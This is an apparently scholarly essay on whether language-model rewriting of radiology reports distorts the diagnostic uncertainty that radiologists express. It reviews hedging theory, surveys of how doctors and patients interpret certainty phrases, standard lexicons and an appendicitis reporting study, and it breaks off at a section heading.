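# Does Language Model Rewriting Change the Uncertainty That Experts Intended to Convey?

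## How a text carries an expert's uncertainty

Experts often write about things they cannot be sure of, and they choose their words to show it. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "likely" or "cannot exclude". Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and scans for other doctors, rely on hedges so much that their field has a term, "diagnostic certainty phrase", for any phrase that shows how sure the radiologist is of a diagnosis.

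Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now rewrite a good deal of this prose. People use them to polish, shorten or simplify it. Ansari notes in *The Slop Paradox* (2026) that clinical documentation tools increasingly use them to summarise, standardise and reformat radiology reports. Users of these tools want the wording to change but the medical content to stay the same, which is difficult with hedges because they look like style but are part of the diagnosis.

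Suppose a radiologist sees overexpanded lungs on a chest X-ray and writes that they may reflect COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease common in smokers). Someone then asks a language model to paraphrase the sentence. In the paraphrase, the lungs are overexpanded because of COPD. The observation and the disease are the same, but a possible explanation has become a definite one. Asthma can also overexpand the lungs, but a reader of the paraphrase has little reason to consider it.

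Intended certainty is how probable the radiologist thought COPD was while writing, perhaps about even odds. A researcher can't determine this from the text and would have to ask the radiologist. Expressed certainty is how sure the wording sounds, judged from the text alone. "May reflect" sounds tentative, while "because of" sounds settled. Perceived certainty is how probable a given reader thinks COPD is after reading, and it can differ between readers of the same sentence.

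A text can misstate an expert's certainty before any model rewrites it. A radiologist who is nearly sure may write "possible" out of habit or caution. In *Radiology reporting*, a radiologist's review of how colleagues write, Brady (2018) accepts that some doubt is unavoidable because no test is always right, but complains that radiologists also hedge to avoid ever being proved wrong. Such hedging makes the expressed certainty lower than the intended certainty. A rewrite can then change the expressed certainty again. If the rewrite was supposed to keep the meaning, this change is a certainty distortion. It is inflation if the new text sounds surer, as in the COPD paraphrase, and deflation if it sounds less sure. Finally, even when a rewrite preserves a "may", a reader can take it for near-certainty or for a formality.

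These errors can also cancel. If an overcautious radiologist writes "possible" and a model changes it to "probable", the result may be closer to what the radiologist believed. That would be luck, since the word "possible" was the model's only evidence of that belief.

### What a hedge does, and what it is not

In *Hedging in discourse*, the philosopher Peter van Elswyk argues that speakers who state something without a hedge signal, by default, that they know it. If someone asks which plant wilted and you answer, "The monstera wilted," you signal that you know. If you add "I think" or "probably", you give the same answer but withdraw that signal. One test is to put "I don't know" before the answer. "I don't know. But the monstera wilted" sounds like a contradiction, while "I don't know. But I think the monstera wilted" sounds normal. Another test is to reply "How do you know?", which is a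 fair challenge to the flat answer but an odd one to the hedged answer.

Some philosophers dispute whether these tests show that knowledge is the standard. The argument about rewriting needs only the weaker claim that a sentence without a hedge expresses commitment to its content. Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* describes the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences as a difference in how forcefully the speaker backs the content. A model that deletes "may" from the COPD sentence therefore presents the radiologist as fully backing a diagnosis that the radiologist only suggested.

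Hedges take several grammatical forms. The most familiar are modal verbs such as "may", "might" and "could", but weak verbs ("suggest", "appear", "think"), adverbs like "probably" and adjectives like "possible" also convey uncertainty. Attribution is a less obvious form. "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted" is a weaker answer than "The monstera wilted", even though the speaker hasn't expressed any doubt of their own. Similarly, a radiologist might write that the referring doctor suspects COPD. If a model drops the attribution, the suspicion will seem to be the radiologist's.

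Clinical writers also express doubt through whole clauses. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026), a benchmark study of how models handle doubt in clinical notes, counts lists of alternative diagnoses, remarks that the evidence is incomplete, and recommendations for follow-up tests as expressions of doubt. In some notes, a question mark next to a disease means that someone still has to check for it. So a model can keep every "may" in a report and still make the report sound more certain, for instance by cutting the sentence that explains how poor the image was.

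A list of hedge words would miss some of this, and it would also flag words that aren't being used to hedge. Van Elswyk points out that "might" is not a hedge when the question is about possibility. A speaker who replies "It might have" to "Might the monstera have wilted?" has answered the question fully. Similarly, a radiologist who writes that COPD is possible, because a colleague asked whether it was, may be entirely confident of that answer. A summary could easily leave out the colleague's question, and the same words would then read as a tentative diagnosis.

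Negation differs from hedging. "No pneumonia" is a firm statement, so Du and colleagues give certain absence its own level in their scheme. In *The BioScope corpus*, Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008) had already separated the two when they built a collection of more than 20,000 sentences from medical and biological texts. They marked negative and speculative keywords separately, and also marked each keyword's scope, which is the stretch of the sentence it governs. *Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations*, a later paper that draws on the same corpus, explains the practical reason for this. Software that collects facts from biology papers, such as which proteins interact, must keep suspected interactions separate from established ones.

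Scope matters because a rewrite can keep a hedge but attach it to the wrong claim. For example, a careless rewrite might turn "definite fluid around the lung and possible pneumonia" into "possible fluid around the lung and definite pneumonia". Du and colleagues therefore work with cue-target pairs, each of which joins a hedge or negation to the medical claim it applies to. In "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", the cue is "cannot be excluded" and the target is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. This cue contains a "not" but leaves the diagnosis open, so grammar is a poor guide to whether a cue expresses negation or uncertainty.

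Specialists do not always agree on whether a phrase expresses certainty or uncertainty. Du and colleagues list "no evidence of" as a cue for certain absence, but Brady lists it among phrases that make a report less certain. Brady's reading is understandable, because a radiologist who writes "no evidence of a fracture" has not quite said that there is no fracture.

Vagueness is easy to mistake for hedging. "The monstera sorta wilted" is a confident claim about a partial wilting, because "sorta" changes the content of the claim and not the speaker's commitment to it. In radiology, "mildly overexpanded lungs" describes a degree, while "the lungs may be overexpanded" expresses doubt about whether they are overexpanded at all. Both sound careful, but a model that replaces the second with the first turns an uncertain finding into a definite mild one. Linguists sometimes call a hedge on commitment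 a shield, a usage van Elswyk traces to Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*. They analysed how doctors in a large paediatric intensive-care unit talked to one another, and found uncertainty in the technical medicine as well as in its ethics and emotions.

### The radiology report and its readers

A radiology report is a formal document with legal weight, in which the radiologist commits to an official interpretation of one examination. Brady cites a letter from May 1896 as one of the earliest surviving examples. In it, a New York doctor described an abdominal X-ray to a colleague, listing the visible bones and noting the absence of kidney stones. Brady considers the letter little different from a prose report today.

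Many modern reports have two main parts. The findings describe what the radiologist saw, such as the size of the heart or a cloudy patch in the right lung. The impression, which Brady calls the conclusion, gives the radiologist's interpretation. The two parts can contain different kinds of doubt. A radiologist may be unsure whether the cloudy patch is there at all, or may see it clearly but be unsure whether it is pneumonia. The division is not strict, since an interpretation like the one about COPD can appear in the findings.

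The first reader is usually the doctor who requested the scan. That doctor is probably in a hurry and wants the relevant abnormalities, a coherent opinion on their cause and perhaps advice on further tests. Hospital doctors can often walk over and ask the radiologist what a phrase meant. Brady notes that family doctors mostly cannot, and that they depend more on the words. When radiologists report off-site, they and the reader may never have met. Patients also read the reports, now that hospitals share records through online portals. *Generating colloquial radiology reports with large language models* cites a finding that standard reports require more than a 13th-grade reading level, roughly that of a first-year college student in the United States. That difficulty is a good reason to want plain-language versions, but it also means that the people who rely on those versions are the least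 able to check them against the original.

A hedge can change what the reader does next. In an example from MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports*, if a radiologist writes that pneumonia is "possible", the doctor might order a CT scan to confirm it. If the radiologist writes "likely", the doctor might start antibiotics at once and also order further tests. Du and colleagues similarly contrast a possible diagnosis, which may call for more imaging, with a definite one, which may lead straight to treatment.

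Overstating an expert's certainty can lead doctors to prescribe a drug for a disease the patient does not have, or to stop looking for the one the patient does have. Understating it can delay treatment, or send a patient back for a scan that the radiologist thought unnecessary. Brady cites another author's suggestion that radiologists write "almost certainly absent" when they want the investigations to stop, and a rewrite that softened this to "probably absent" would defeat that purpose.

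### How much freedom the model has

"Rewriting" covers tasks that have little in common. Correcting grammar gives the model almost no freedom to change the text. It may fix a verb or a comma, but changing "may reflect" to "reflects" is a mistake.

A model that paraphrases a text has to reword the hedges too, and English has few exact equivalents for them. Two radiologists could disagree about whether "suggestive of" is as strong as "may reflect", and some small shifts will always be matters of opinion. Standardising a report, one of the three tasks Ansari set for models, can force a larger change. If the target format allows only a few fixed phrases, a hedge whose strength falls between two of them has to become stronger or weaker.

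A model that summarizes a text must also choose what to keep. Du and colleagues asked models for a handoff summary, a short account for the clinician who takes over a patient's care, because models may well cut words of doubt such as "possible" when they shorten a text. The model may also leave out the diagnosis. That is an omission rather than a change in certainty, but the next doctor still loses the warning. Ansari's other two tasks were a summary for the electronic health record and a teaching case. The teaching case changes the purpose of the text as well as its length. Teachers tend to like cases with an answer, so a model might settle a question that the radiologist left open.

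A plain-language version has to explain as well as shorten. "Cannot exclude" is a technical phrase that most patients have never had to interpret, and a helpful version may need an extra sentence about what the X-ray could and could not show. The model must estimate how much doubt the phrase conveys to a radiologist, then write something that conveys about as much to a layperson. Keeping the phrase word for word would preserve the expressed certainty but might still mislead the patient.

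Writing an impression from the findings is only partly a rewrite, and it gives the model the most freedom. If the findings mention overexpanded lungs but not their cause, the model has no hedge to copy. It has to estimate how likely COPD is without the image and often without the patient's history. Researchers can check whether the model kept the doubts already in the findings, but they have to compare everything else with the impression a radiologist wrote or with what turned out to be wrong with the patient.

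### True, justified or faithful

If the patient with the overexpanded lungs does have COPD, the paraphrase was true but still misrepresented the radiologist. A claim's truth depends on the patient's condition, which later tests can often establish.

Whether the confidence was justified depends on the evidence, and a single patient is not enough to judge it. Researchers usually check calibration across many cases, which means comparing stated confidence with how often the claims turn out true. In an example from MIT News, a weather app that gives an 83 percent chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains about 83 percent of the times it makes that forecast.

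A rewrite has source fidelity if it expresses the same certainty as the text it came from, whether or not that certainty is justified. A reader can check this by comparing the two texts, without examining the patient.

Preserving an expert's stated uncertainty can conflict with informing the reader accurately. Suppose a radiologist writes "very likely" about diagnoses that prove right only half the time. A faithful model passes on the overconfidence, while one that weakens the phrase to "possibly" is unfaithful but may well leave the reader better informed. Patients benefit from accurate probabilities, which is a reason to prefer the second model. But a model paraphrasing a sentence has not seen the X-ray and has no record of how that radiologist's past diagnoses turned out. The reader also believes the opinion is the radiologist's, so they cannot tell a silent correction from an error. The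 MIT researchers instead give the radiologist suggested certainty phrases that would better match how often a condition is present, and the radiologist, who is responsible for the report, can accept or refuse them.

Du and colleagues test whether the doubt expressed in a clinical note carries over to the text a model writes from it. They separately test whether a model can classify and rank hedges when asked directly. They do not examine the model's confidence in its own output.

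## How radiologists word their doubt and how readers take it

Before a model rewrites a radiology report, the radiologist has put some degree of doubt into words, and readers of the original have judged how much doubt those words convey. Researchers have studied both steps for more than twenty years, mostly by counting phrases in archived reports and asking doctors and patients what the phrases mean to them.

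### How often radiologists hedge, and in which words

At one academic medical centre, researchers searched 370,881 reports from 2016 for diagnostic certainty phrases. Of these reports, 159,151 (43 percent) contained at least one such phrase. Among reports on CT scans, the share was 68 percent.

Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020), in *Between Always and Never*, ran a similar search on the impressions of 642,569 reports signed by 171 radiologists at one hospital over five years. They found an uncertainty term in 33.8 percent. Their long list of terms included "versus", "no definite" and "too small to", but the general X-ray service, which produced two thirds of the reports, lowered the overall figure. Radiologists there hedged in only 29.5 percent of reports, compared with about 55 percent in chest and abdominal imaging.

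To check the search, two radiologists who had not seen the word list read samples of the impressions and judged whether each one expressed uncertainty. The search results matched the first radiologist's judgments in 91 percent of cases and the second's in 84 percent. But the second radiologist saw no uncertainty in about a third of the impressions the search had flagged.

Such counts measure how often radiologists hedge but not how much doubt they mean to express. A survey at one academic hospital came closer to measuring that doubt. For each of six levels of certainty, 142 of 239 radiologists picked the phrase they preferred from a list of sixteen common ones.

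| Level of certainty | Most popular phrase | Radiologists who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent confident | "consistent with" | 45.1% |
| Very high likelihood | "highly suggestive of" | 46.5% |
| High likelihood | "most likely" | 31.0% |
| Intermediate likelihood | "may represent" | 50.7% |
| Low likelihood | "unlikely" | 47.2% |
| Very low likelihood | "very unlikely" | 40.1% |

Only "may represent" won a majority, and barely. The researchers summarised the disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares how much people disagreed with how much they would have disagreed by chance:

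α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when the answers match no better than random ones would. Researchers often want an alpha of about 0.8 before they treat judgements as reliable. The radiologists' alpha was 0.217, which means they disagreed about 78 percent as much as random answers would have.

Radiologists may still understand one another despite this poor score. If one always writes "probably" and another always writes "likely", their word choices disagree, but each may still read the other's word correctly. The survey gives this some support, because the sixteen phrases fell into six clusters that radiologists used for similar levels of certainty. But because alpha is low, a reader can't infer much from a radiologist's choice between phrases with similar meanings.

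Radiologists also differ in how often they hedge. In Callen and colleagues' data, individuals used uncertainty terms in 20 to 55 percent of their reports, with wide variation even within one speciality. Years of experience did not explain the variation, but the researchers could test this on only 20 radiologists who had signed enough reports, so they might have missed a modest effect. In the 2016 search, individual radiologists also differed in how often they chose phrases whose strength doctors agree on, and the type of scan, the speciality and the presence of a trainee did not account for these differences.

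The word "possible" probably deserves more attention when it comes from a radiologist who hedges in a fifth of reports than when it comes from one who hedges in more than half. A doctor who has worked with both radiologists can allow for this difference, but a model given a single report can't, because it has no information about how often the radiologist hedges.

### Why they hedge

Much of the doubt radiologists express is real, and some parts of the body are harder to read than others. Callen and colleagues suggest that chest and abdominal radiologists hedge more because of the diseases they look for and because the organs in those areas lie close together.

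Sometimes the radiologist lacks information that the referring doctor has. A shadow in the lung means one thing in a patient with a fever and another in a lifelong smoker who is losing weight, and the request form may mention neither. In Callen and colleagues' data, radiologists hedged in 40.3 percent of reports on inpatients and 28.0 percent of reports on outpatients. The researchers suggest this may be because inpatients are sicker or because their doctors send vaguer requests. However, the gap was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for speciality and report length, so neither explanation has firm support.

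Radiologists also hedge because they fear lawsuits. The Health Care Blog's *The Radiology Report* (2016) gives the example of a radiologist who writes that a small clot in the lung is "not entirely excluded with absolute certainty". Clinicians learn nothing from this, because they already know that no scan offers absolute certainty, but it passes the legal responsibility back to them. Hedging may not protect radiologists from liability, however, according to evidence cited in *The rules of actionable reporting*, a guide for radiologists.

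Radiologists write some hedges out of habit. In an essay on KevinMD (2016), a radiologist recalls picking up several verbal tics within six months of starting training. One was "clinically correlate", an instruction to compare the scan with the patient's symptoms, which appeared three times in a row in one report. A senior colleague asked how the trainee would feel if doctors wrote "correlate with images" on their requests.

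In *What happens when radiologists hedge even when certain*, Maglaya reports that Jenny Hoang, a radiologist at Duke University, also attributes hedging to inexperience and to the belief that imaging is never definitive. Callen and colleagues' data do not support the point about inexperience, but their study compared only fully qualified radiologists, not trainees.

A radiologist may write "possible pneumonia" because the shadow is faint, because the request form was empty, because they fear a lawsuit, or because they are a trainee who hedges by habit. Readers can't tell which from the phrase alone.

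### What other doctors take the phrases to mean

Many later papers build on *Is terminology used effectively to convey diagnostic certainty in radiology reports?* (2003), in which Khorasani, Bates and colleagues asked radiologists and referring doctors to rank 15 phrases from most to least certain. The two groups agreed poorly. *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty*, one of these later papers, lists only three phrases as having good agreement: "diagnostic of", "represents" and "unlikely".

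The later study searched for those three phrases in 5,598 abdominal imaging reports from one hospital. Radiologists used a diagnostic certainty phrase in 2,071 of the reports, but only 119 of those, or about 6 percent, contained one of the three. They mostly wrote "likely" and "may represent" instead. Radiologists seldom use the phrases that doctors agree about, probably because two of the three suit only diagnoses that are close to settled.

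Asking people to rank terms may exaggerate how much they disagree. Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues point out in *How certain are radiologists* that people find it hard to put a dozen terms in order consistently. Someone who thinks "probably" and "likely" are equally strong still has to place one above the other, and two such people who choose differently will seem to disagree.

Lakhani and colleagues instead asked radiologists at a large teaching hospital to place 26 terms on a five-point scale, from very low probability (under 10 percent) to very high (over 90 percent). The 54 who replied were fairly consistent. "Probably", "likely" and "suggestive" all averaged about 3.7, close to the point labelled 75 percent, and most radiologists stayed within one point of the average. The researchers attribute this consistency to the scale, but they had no comparison group that answered without it.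 They also did not survey referring doctors.

In *Radiology Reports*, Lee and Whitehead (2017) surveyed 33 radiologists and 67 non-radiologists at a university medical centre, who chose percentage ranges for 36 expressions. Most people in the two groups chose matching ranges for 25 of them. The other 11 included everyday phrases such as "consistent with" and "may represent", and even the word "normal".

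Whitehead, Forbess and Lee (2013), in *Radiology Reports*, analyzed what appear to be the same 100 questionnaires earlier and produced a different list of disputed phrases. Only three of their ten items, "evidence of", "normal" and "mildly limited", are on both lists. We can safely conclude from the two analyses that there is partial agreement, but they are weak evidence about which phrases a radiologist should avoid.

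Emergency physicians often act on a radiology report within minutes, and two surveys compared how they and radiologists interpret its wording. For *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, researchers at one academic hospital asked 42 emergency physicians and 32 radiologists whether each of 18 phrases meant a probability of under 10, about 25, about 50, about 75 or over 90 percent. The two groups agreed on most phrases. The exception was "compatible with", which radiologists took to mean a higher probability than emergency physicians did.

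In the *Multicenter survey clarifying phrases in emergency radiology reports* (2022), radiologists and the doctors who read their reports at seven American centres again differed over "compatible with". The phrase's literal meaning may explain the disagreement. A runny nose is compatible with flu, in the sense that flu does not rule it out, but a radiologist who writes "compatible with appendicitis" usually means that the patient has appendicitis. The two groups also differed over a remark about liver lesions too small to characterise, but gave similar average percentages for the other phrases. Answers within each group ranged widely.

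This pattern is clearest in a survey at a cancer centre in São Paulo, where Da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022, *Communication in radiology*) asked 56 radiologists and 50 other physicians to rate ten terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). The two groups' averages nearly matched. "Suggestive" averaged 7.80 among radiologists and 7.59 among the other physicians, and "compatible" averaged 9.21 and 9.24. Yet agreement by kappa, another statistic that discounts chance, was only 0.10 to 0.35. At least one radiologist rated "compatible" 1 while others rated it 10, and radiologists' ratings of "possible" ranged from 2 to 9.

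Some of the most extreme answers may come from people who read the scale backwards, since a radiologist is unlikely to think "compatible with cancer" argues against cancer. Even so, radiologists and physicians can agree on average about what a phrase means and still often misunderstand each other. Suppose half of all radiologists use a phrase to mean 30 percent and half use it to mean 70, and the physicians who read it are split the same way. Both groups average 50 percent, but in half of all cases the writer and the reader are 40 points apart. The spread matters more than the average for a patient, whose care depends on one radiologist and one reader.

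Diagnostic Imaging's *How is terminology between radiologists and primary care providers interpreted?* describes the one survey that included family doctors. The questionnaire covered ten phrases in a hypothetical report on cancer that might have spread. Most radiologists and primary care providers agreed on what the phrases meant, with "diagnostic for" and "represents" as the strongest. This is fairly reassuring, because family doctors depend heavily on the written words and might be expected to suffer most from disagreement.

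### What patients take them to mean

Patients have had no training in these conventions. *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear* (Ridley, 2016) describes a survey by the radiology resident Marina Mityul and colleagues. Of those invited, 115 of the 138 patients, who were waiting for scans, and 59 of the 133 radiologists took part. They read ten phrases about metastatic disease (cancer that has spread) and chose how likely each phrase made it: 0 to 25 percent, 26 to 50, 51 to 75, 76 to 99, or 100. The two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten phrases. The median answers for seven of them were as follows.

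| Phrase about metastatic disease | Patients | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| "diagnostic for" | 76–99% | 100% |
| "consistent with" | 51–75% | 76–99% |
| "likely represent" | 51–75% | 76–99% |
| "probably" | 100% | 76–99% |
| "suspicious for" | 26–50% | 51–75% |
| "may represent" | 51–75% | 26–50% |
| "cannot be excluded" | 26–50% | 26–50% |

Patients took most of the strong phrases to express less certainty than radiologists did, but they took "cannot be excluded" to express more. The two groups' medians for that phrase fall in the same band, but patients' answers were higher overall, and the difference was statistically significant. The apparent gap for "may represent" was not significant. Patients therefore distinguished less sharply than radiologists between phrases meant to confirm cancer and phrases meant to convey only a slight possibility of it.

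The exception is "probably", which at least half of the patients took to mean 100 percent. They therefore ranked it above "diagnostic for", the phrase that radiologists consider close to proof. Patients may have been more confident about a word they use every day. If so, putting a report into plain language could make a claim sound stronger to patients than the definitions of the words suggest. A model that replaces "consistent with metastatic disease" with "probably metastatic disease" has nominally weakened the claim slightly, but these patients would have taken it as a much stronger one.

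The study covered a single hospital over two days, and two thirds of the patients had completed college, so less educated readers might answer differently. The patients also judged isolated phrases about a hypothetical cancer. Someone reading a report on their own scan has the rest of the text for context and much more reason to be frightened.

### The case of "cannot exclude"

"Cannot exclude" and its variants "cannot rule out" and "not excluded" are among the hardest phrases for readers to interpret, because radiologists use them for at least three purposes.

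"Not excluded" can signal a low probability. The radiologist sees something slightly odd, thinks it is probably nothing, and mentions the disease for completeness. The 54 radiologists in Lakhani and colleagues' survey mostly understood the phrase this way. Their average score for it was 1.56, about halfway between the scale points for under 10 percent and about 25 percent. But their answers varied more than for any other term in the published results.

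The phrase "does not exclude" can describe a limit of the scan. The Health Care Blog mentions the standard reminder that a CT scan of the neck does not exclude a ligament injury. CT shows broken bones well and torn ligaments poorly, so a scan without a fracture should barely change the reader's estimate of whether a ligament is injured. That estimate might be high for a patient with severe neck pain after a car crash and very low for someone who slipped on a step. No single percentage can translate the phrase in this use, because the radiologist has not given an estimate.

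Finally, radiologists can hedge to protect themselves, as when one says they cannot exclude a small clot "with absolute certainty". The radiologist may believe that the patient is fine.

These meanings call for different actions. A low probability may justify watching and waiting, while a limit of the scan may justify a different scan, such as an MRI. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* studied software that flags important findings for clinicians. The study treated a statement that the scan could not assess a disease as unrelated to any abnormality, but it treated speculation about a possible real abnormality as equivalent to a positive finding. A system that handled every "cannot exclude" alike would raise false alarms or miss warnings.

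Talking to the radiologist usually settles what a report meant. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Having Said That (in Radiologyspeak)* (2017), a radiologist says that many colleagues will speak plainly off the record. For example, a colleague who wrote that diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, could not be excluded might explain, when asked, that any case would have to be extremely mild and free of complications. That explanation is far more useful than the phrase, but it never reaches the written report, so it is unavailable to a patient reading the report at home or a model summarising it.

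### Is there too much hedging?

Radiologists have argued about hedging for decades, partly because the word has two senses. Linguists call any phrase that weakens a claim a hedge, whether or not the doubt is honest. *The rules of actionable reporting* uses "hedging" only for statements that evade commitment, and contrasts it with appropriate expressions of uncertainty.

Critics mainly complain that evasive phrases hide the radiologist's real opinion. Brady writes that clinicians see consistently hedged reports as useless and lose respect for the profession. He borrows the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz's list of "normal imposters", phrases such as "grossly normal", "essentially normal" and "unremarkable" that radiologists use when they could simply write "normal". A reader told that a kidney is "essentially normal" may wonder what is wrong with it. Hoang warns that needless doubt also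 harms patients.

*Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Rosenkrantz on how people react to reports of incidental findings. The likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75 percent when a lesion was described as "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2 percent when it was described as "benign cyst." If both phrases described the same harmless cyst, the longer one led to many unnecessary scans, but a radiologist who really couldn't tell would have been reckless to use the shorter one.

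Zafar and colleagues tried to reduce hedging at a hospital in Karachi with two training sessions. They counted diagnostic certainty phrases in samples of CT and MRI reports before and after the training. The rate fell from about two phrases per report to about one, and the share of strong phrases such as "consistent with" rose from 28 to 46 percent. They call this an improvement in diagnostic confidence, but they did not check whether the more confident reports were right. The samples were also small and contained different diseases. Because radiologists can sound surer just by changing their vocabulary, whether patients benefit depends on whether the radiologists had been too timid before.

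Those who defend hedging point out that the doubt is real. Bruno, Petscavage-Thomas and Abujudeh argue in *Communicating uncertainty in the radiology report* (2017) that radiologists face considerable uncertainty more often than not, and that their reports have often failed to communicate it. The Diagnostic Imaging columnist also defends hedging in moderation, because a falsely certain diagnosis gives the doctor reason to stop looking. More recently, DeSimone, Deng and colleagues wrote *Diagnostic Uncertainty & Improving Diagnostic Certainty in Radiology* (2026) for an academic task force that aimed to reduce uncertainty and to better communicate what remains.

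The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Critics like Brady do not object to honest doubt, and nobody defends a radiologist who writes "possible" about an obvious fracture. The two camps mainly disagree about how many hedges are evasive. Counting phrases cannot settle this, because a radiologist who is unsure and one who is being evasive can both write "possible".

### Fixed phrases with fixed percentages

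One response to the confusion is to agree on a short list of phrases and define them. Panicek and Hricak, in *How sure are you, doctor?*, describe a lexicon that their cancer centre, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, developed in 2009. It has five levels:

- "Consistent with" means more than 90 percent.
- "Suspicious for" or "probable" means about 75 percent.
- "Possible" means about 50 percent.
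- "Less likely" means about 25 percent.
- "Unlikely" means less than 10 percent.

The hospital includes the lexicon in every report so that readers do not have to guess what the terms mean. In an evaluation of prostate MRI reports, researchers counted 49 different expressions of certainty before the hospital adopted the lexicon. Afterwards, radiologists used one of its terms in 85 percent of cases. When radiologists chose terms for higher levels of certainty, pathologists later found more cancers that had spread beyond the edge of the prostate.

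Referring doctors like the idea of a standard lexicon more than radiologists do. In da Silva and colleagues' survey, 86 percent of the non-radiologist physicians fully supported one, compared with 68 percent of the radiologists. Most of the remaining radiologists weren't convinced but would use one when they thought it made sense. Adoption can also be slow. Da Silva and colleagues note that the New York lexicon took five years to introduce and required a change of culture.

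Five levels are also coarse. A radiologist who thinks a diagnosis is about 60 percent likely must choose between "possible" and "probable", and both are off by 10 points or more. The lexicon has no term for a scan that cannot show whether a condition is present, which is one meaning of "cannot exclude". Radiologists who agree that "probable" means 75 percent may still be poorly calibrated, meaning that they are not right 75 percent of the time when they use it.

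A definition also helps only readers who see it. The patients in Mityul's survey took "consistent with" to mean 51 to 75 percent, well below the New York definition. A model summarising a report could copy the phrase exactly but drop the printed key as boilerplate, leaving readers to interpret the phrase without the hospital's definition.

A more ambitious kind of lexicon bases certainty on what the scan shows rather than on the radiologist's choice of words. Such systems have worked well for breast and liver cancer but less well for appendicitis, as researchers in Bangkok found when they tested one alongside ordinary reports.

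### A second reading of the same words

Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring how much of the doubt in radiology reports is only a matter of wording. For *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, they collected 983 CT reports on adults with suspected appendicitis, along with each patient's final diagnosis. One radiologist sorted the reports by the wording of their impressions. "No evidence of appendicitis" counted as negative and "consistent with appendicitis" as positive. "Possible", "equivocal" and "cannot be excluded" counted as indeterminate, a group that included 152 reports (15.5 percent).

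Two other radiologists then reread those 152 reports without looking at the scans. They tried to infer how likely the original radiologist had thought appendicitis was, and sorted the reports again as negative (under 10 percent), positive (over 90 percent) or indeterminate (in between). They moved 33 reports to negative and none to positive, which left 119 indeterminate reports, or 12.0 percent. In one of the 33, the radiologist had written that appendicitis could not be excluded in a patient whose appendix was 7 millimetres wide, a borderline size. The two readers took this to mean a normal appendix.

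Of the 33 patients whose reports they reclassified as negative, only one had appendicitis. That case shows that clearing up an ambiguous phrase can remove a justified warning.

Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues conclude that a meaningful share of the indeterminate reports came from imprecise language rather than unavoidable doubt. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but the first sorting may have inflated the share. The radiologist who did it used only the impression and was instructed to choose "indeterminate" whenever the wording was unclear, while the later readers could consult the whole report. Some of the 33 reports may therefore have been clear enough when read in full. Nobody asked the original radiologists what they had meant, so their intended certainty remains a well-informed guess.

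The researchers also suggest that vague wording may have led to unnecessary operations, since 61.3 percent of patients with indeterminate reports had surgery for presumed appendicitis, against 3.1 percent of those with negative reports. But these figures come from the second sorting, which already counts the 33 ambiguous reports as negative. Only 16 of the 512 patients in that enlarged negative group had surgery, so at most 16 of the 33 did, and the true number may be much smaller. The 61.3 percent is the rate for patients whose reports remained doubtful after a careful second reading, and nearly half of those patients had appendicitis.

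The study partly supports both sides of the argument about hedging. About a fifth of the indeterminate reports became clear on a second reading, which supports the critics. The other four fifths did not. The typical appendix in those reports was 8 millimetres wide, between the 6 millimetres of the negative reports and the 12 of the positive ones, which suggests that these radiologists were mostly hedging about borderline cases.

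The lexicon that based certainty on scan findings indicated more doubt than the radiologists had. It graded each case by the width of the appendix and three signs of inflammation, and placed between 27.9 and 46.1 percent of cases in the middle categories of certainty, depending on whether the upper limit of normal width was 6 or 7 millimetres. Radiologists seem to weigh features that the lexicon leaves out, which is a reason to keep their judgement in the report.

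The Bangkok study also gives a reason to keep the phrase "clinical correlation recommended." In Lee and Whitehead's survey, as Brady recounts, 28 percent of clinicians and 26 percent of radiologists thought it was meaningless, a hedge or an attempt to shift responsibility. But the Bangkok radiologists used such wording in 32.8 percent of the reports that stayed indeterminate, 6.3 percent of the negative ones and 0.9 percent of the positive ones. A model that cuts the phrase as filler would remove a fairly good sign that the radiologist was unsure.

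### What a rewrite starts from

The phrase "appendicitis cannot be excluded" has no single meaning, even before a language model rewrites it. One radiologist in Bangkok used it for an appendix that two colleagues considered normal, and a patient in Mityul's survey might have taken it to mean a 40 percent chance of disease. A spread of probabilities describes such a phrase better than one number does, and a faithful rewrite preserves that ambiguity for the reader.

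A model can still add to the misunderstanding. If it changes "appendicitis cannot be excluded" to "possible appendicitis", it picks one of several readings, and a surgeon who knows the New York lexicon would take the new phrase to mean about 50 percent. But part of the gap between what the radiologist believed and what the reader concludes comes from the original wording. A study that compares only the radiologist's belief with the reader's conclusion will wrongly count that part as the model's error.

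## Turning hedge phrases into probabilities

To measure how much a rewrite has changed the certainty of a claim, researchers need to place phrases like "possible" and "probable" on a scale. Probability is the obvious choice, and the simplest method is to give each phrase one number, as the New York lexicon does. That can work inside a hospital that tells its radiologists what the words mean, but it is too crude to describe how people already use them.

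People use and understand the word "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42, according to studies cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) draws on a synthesis of 20 human studies in which the average was about 37 percent. That average describes neither of the two groups into which the people in those studies split, one near zero and the other near 50 percent.

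The meaning of a hedge phrase also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites a 1986 experiment in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event was common than when it was rare. A doctor might therefore read "possible pneumonia" as more probable than "possible tuberculosis", even if the radiologist meant the same probability by both.

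### From a survey to a curve

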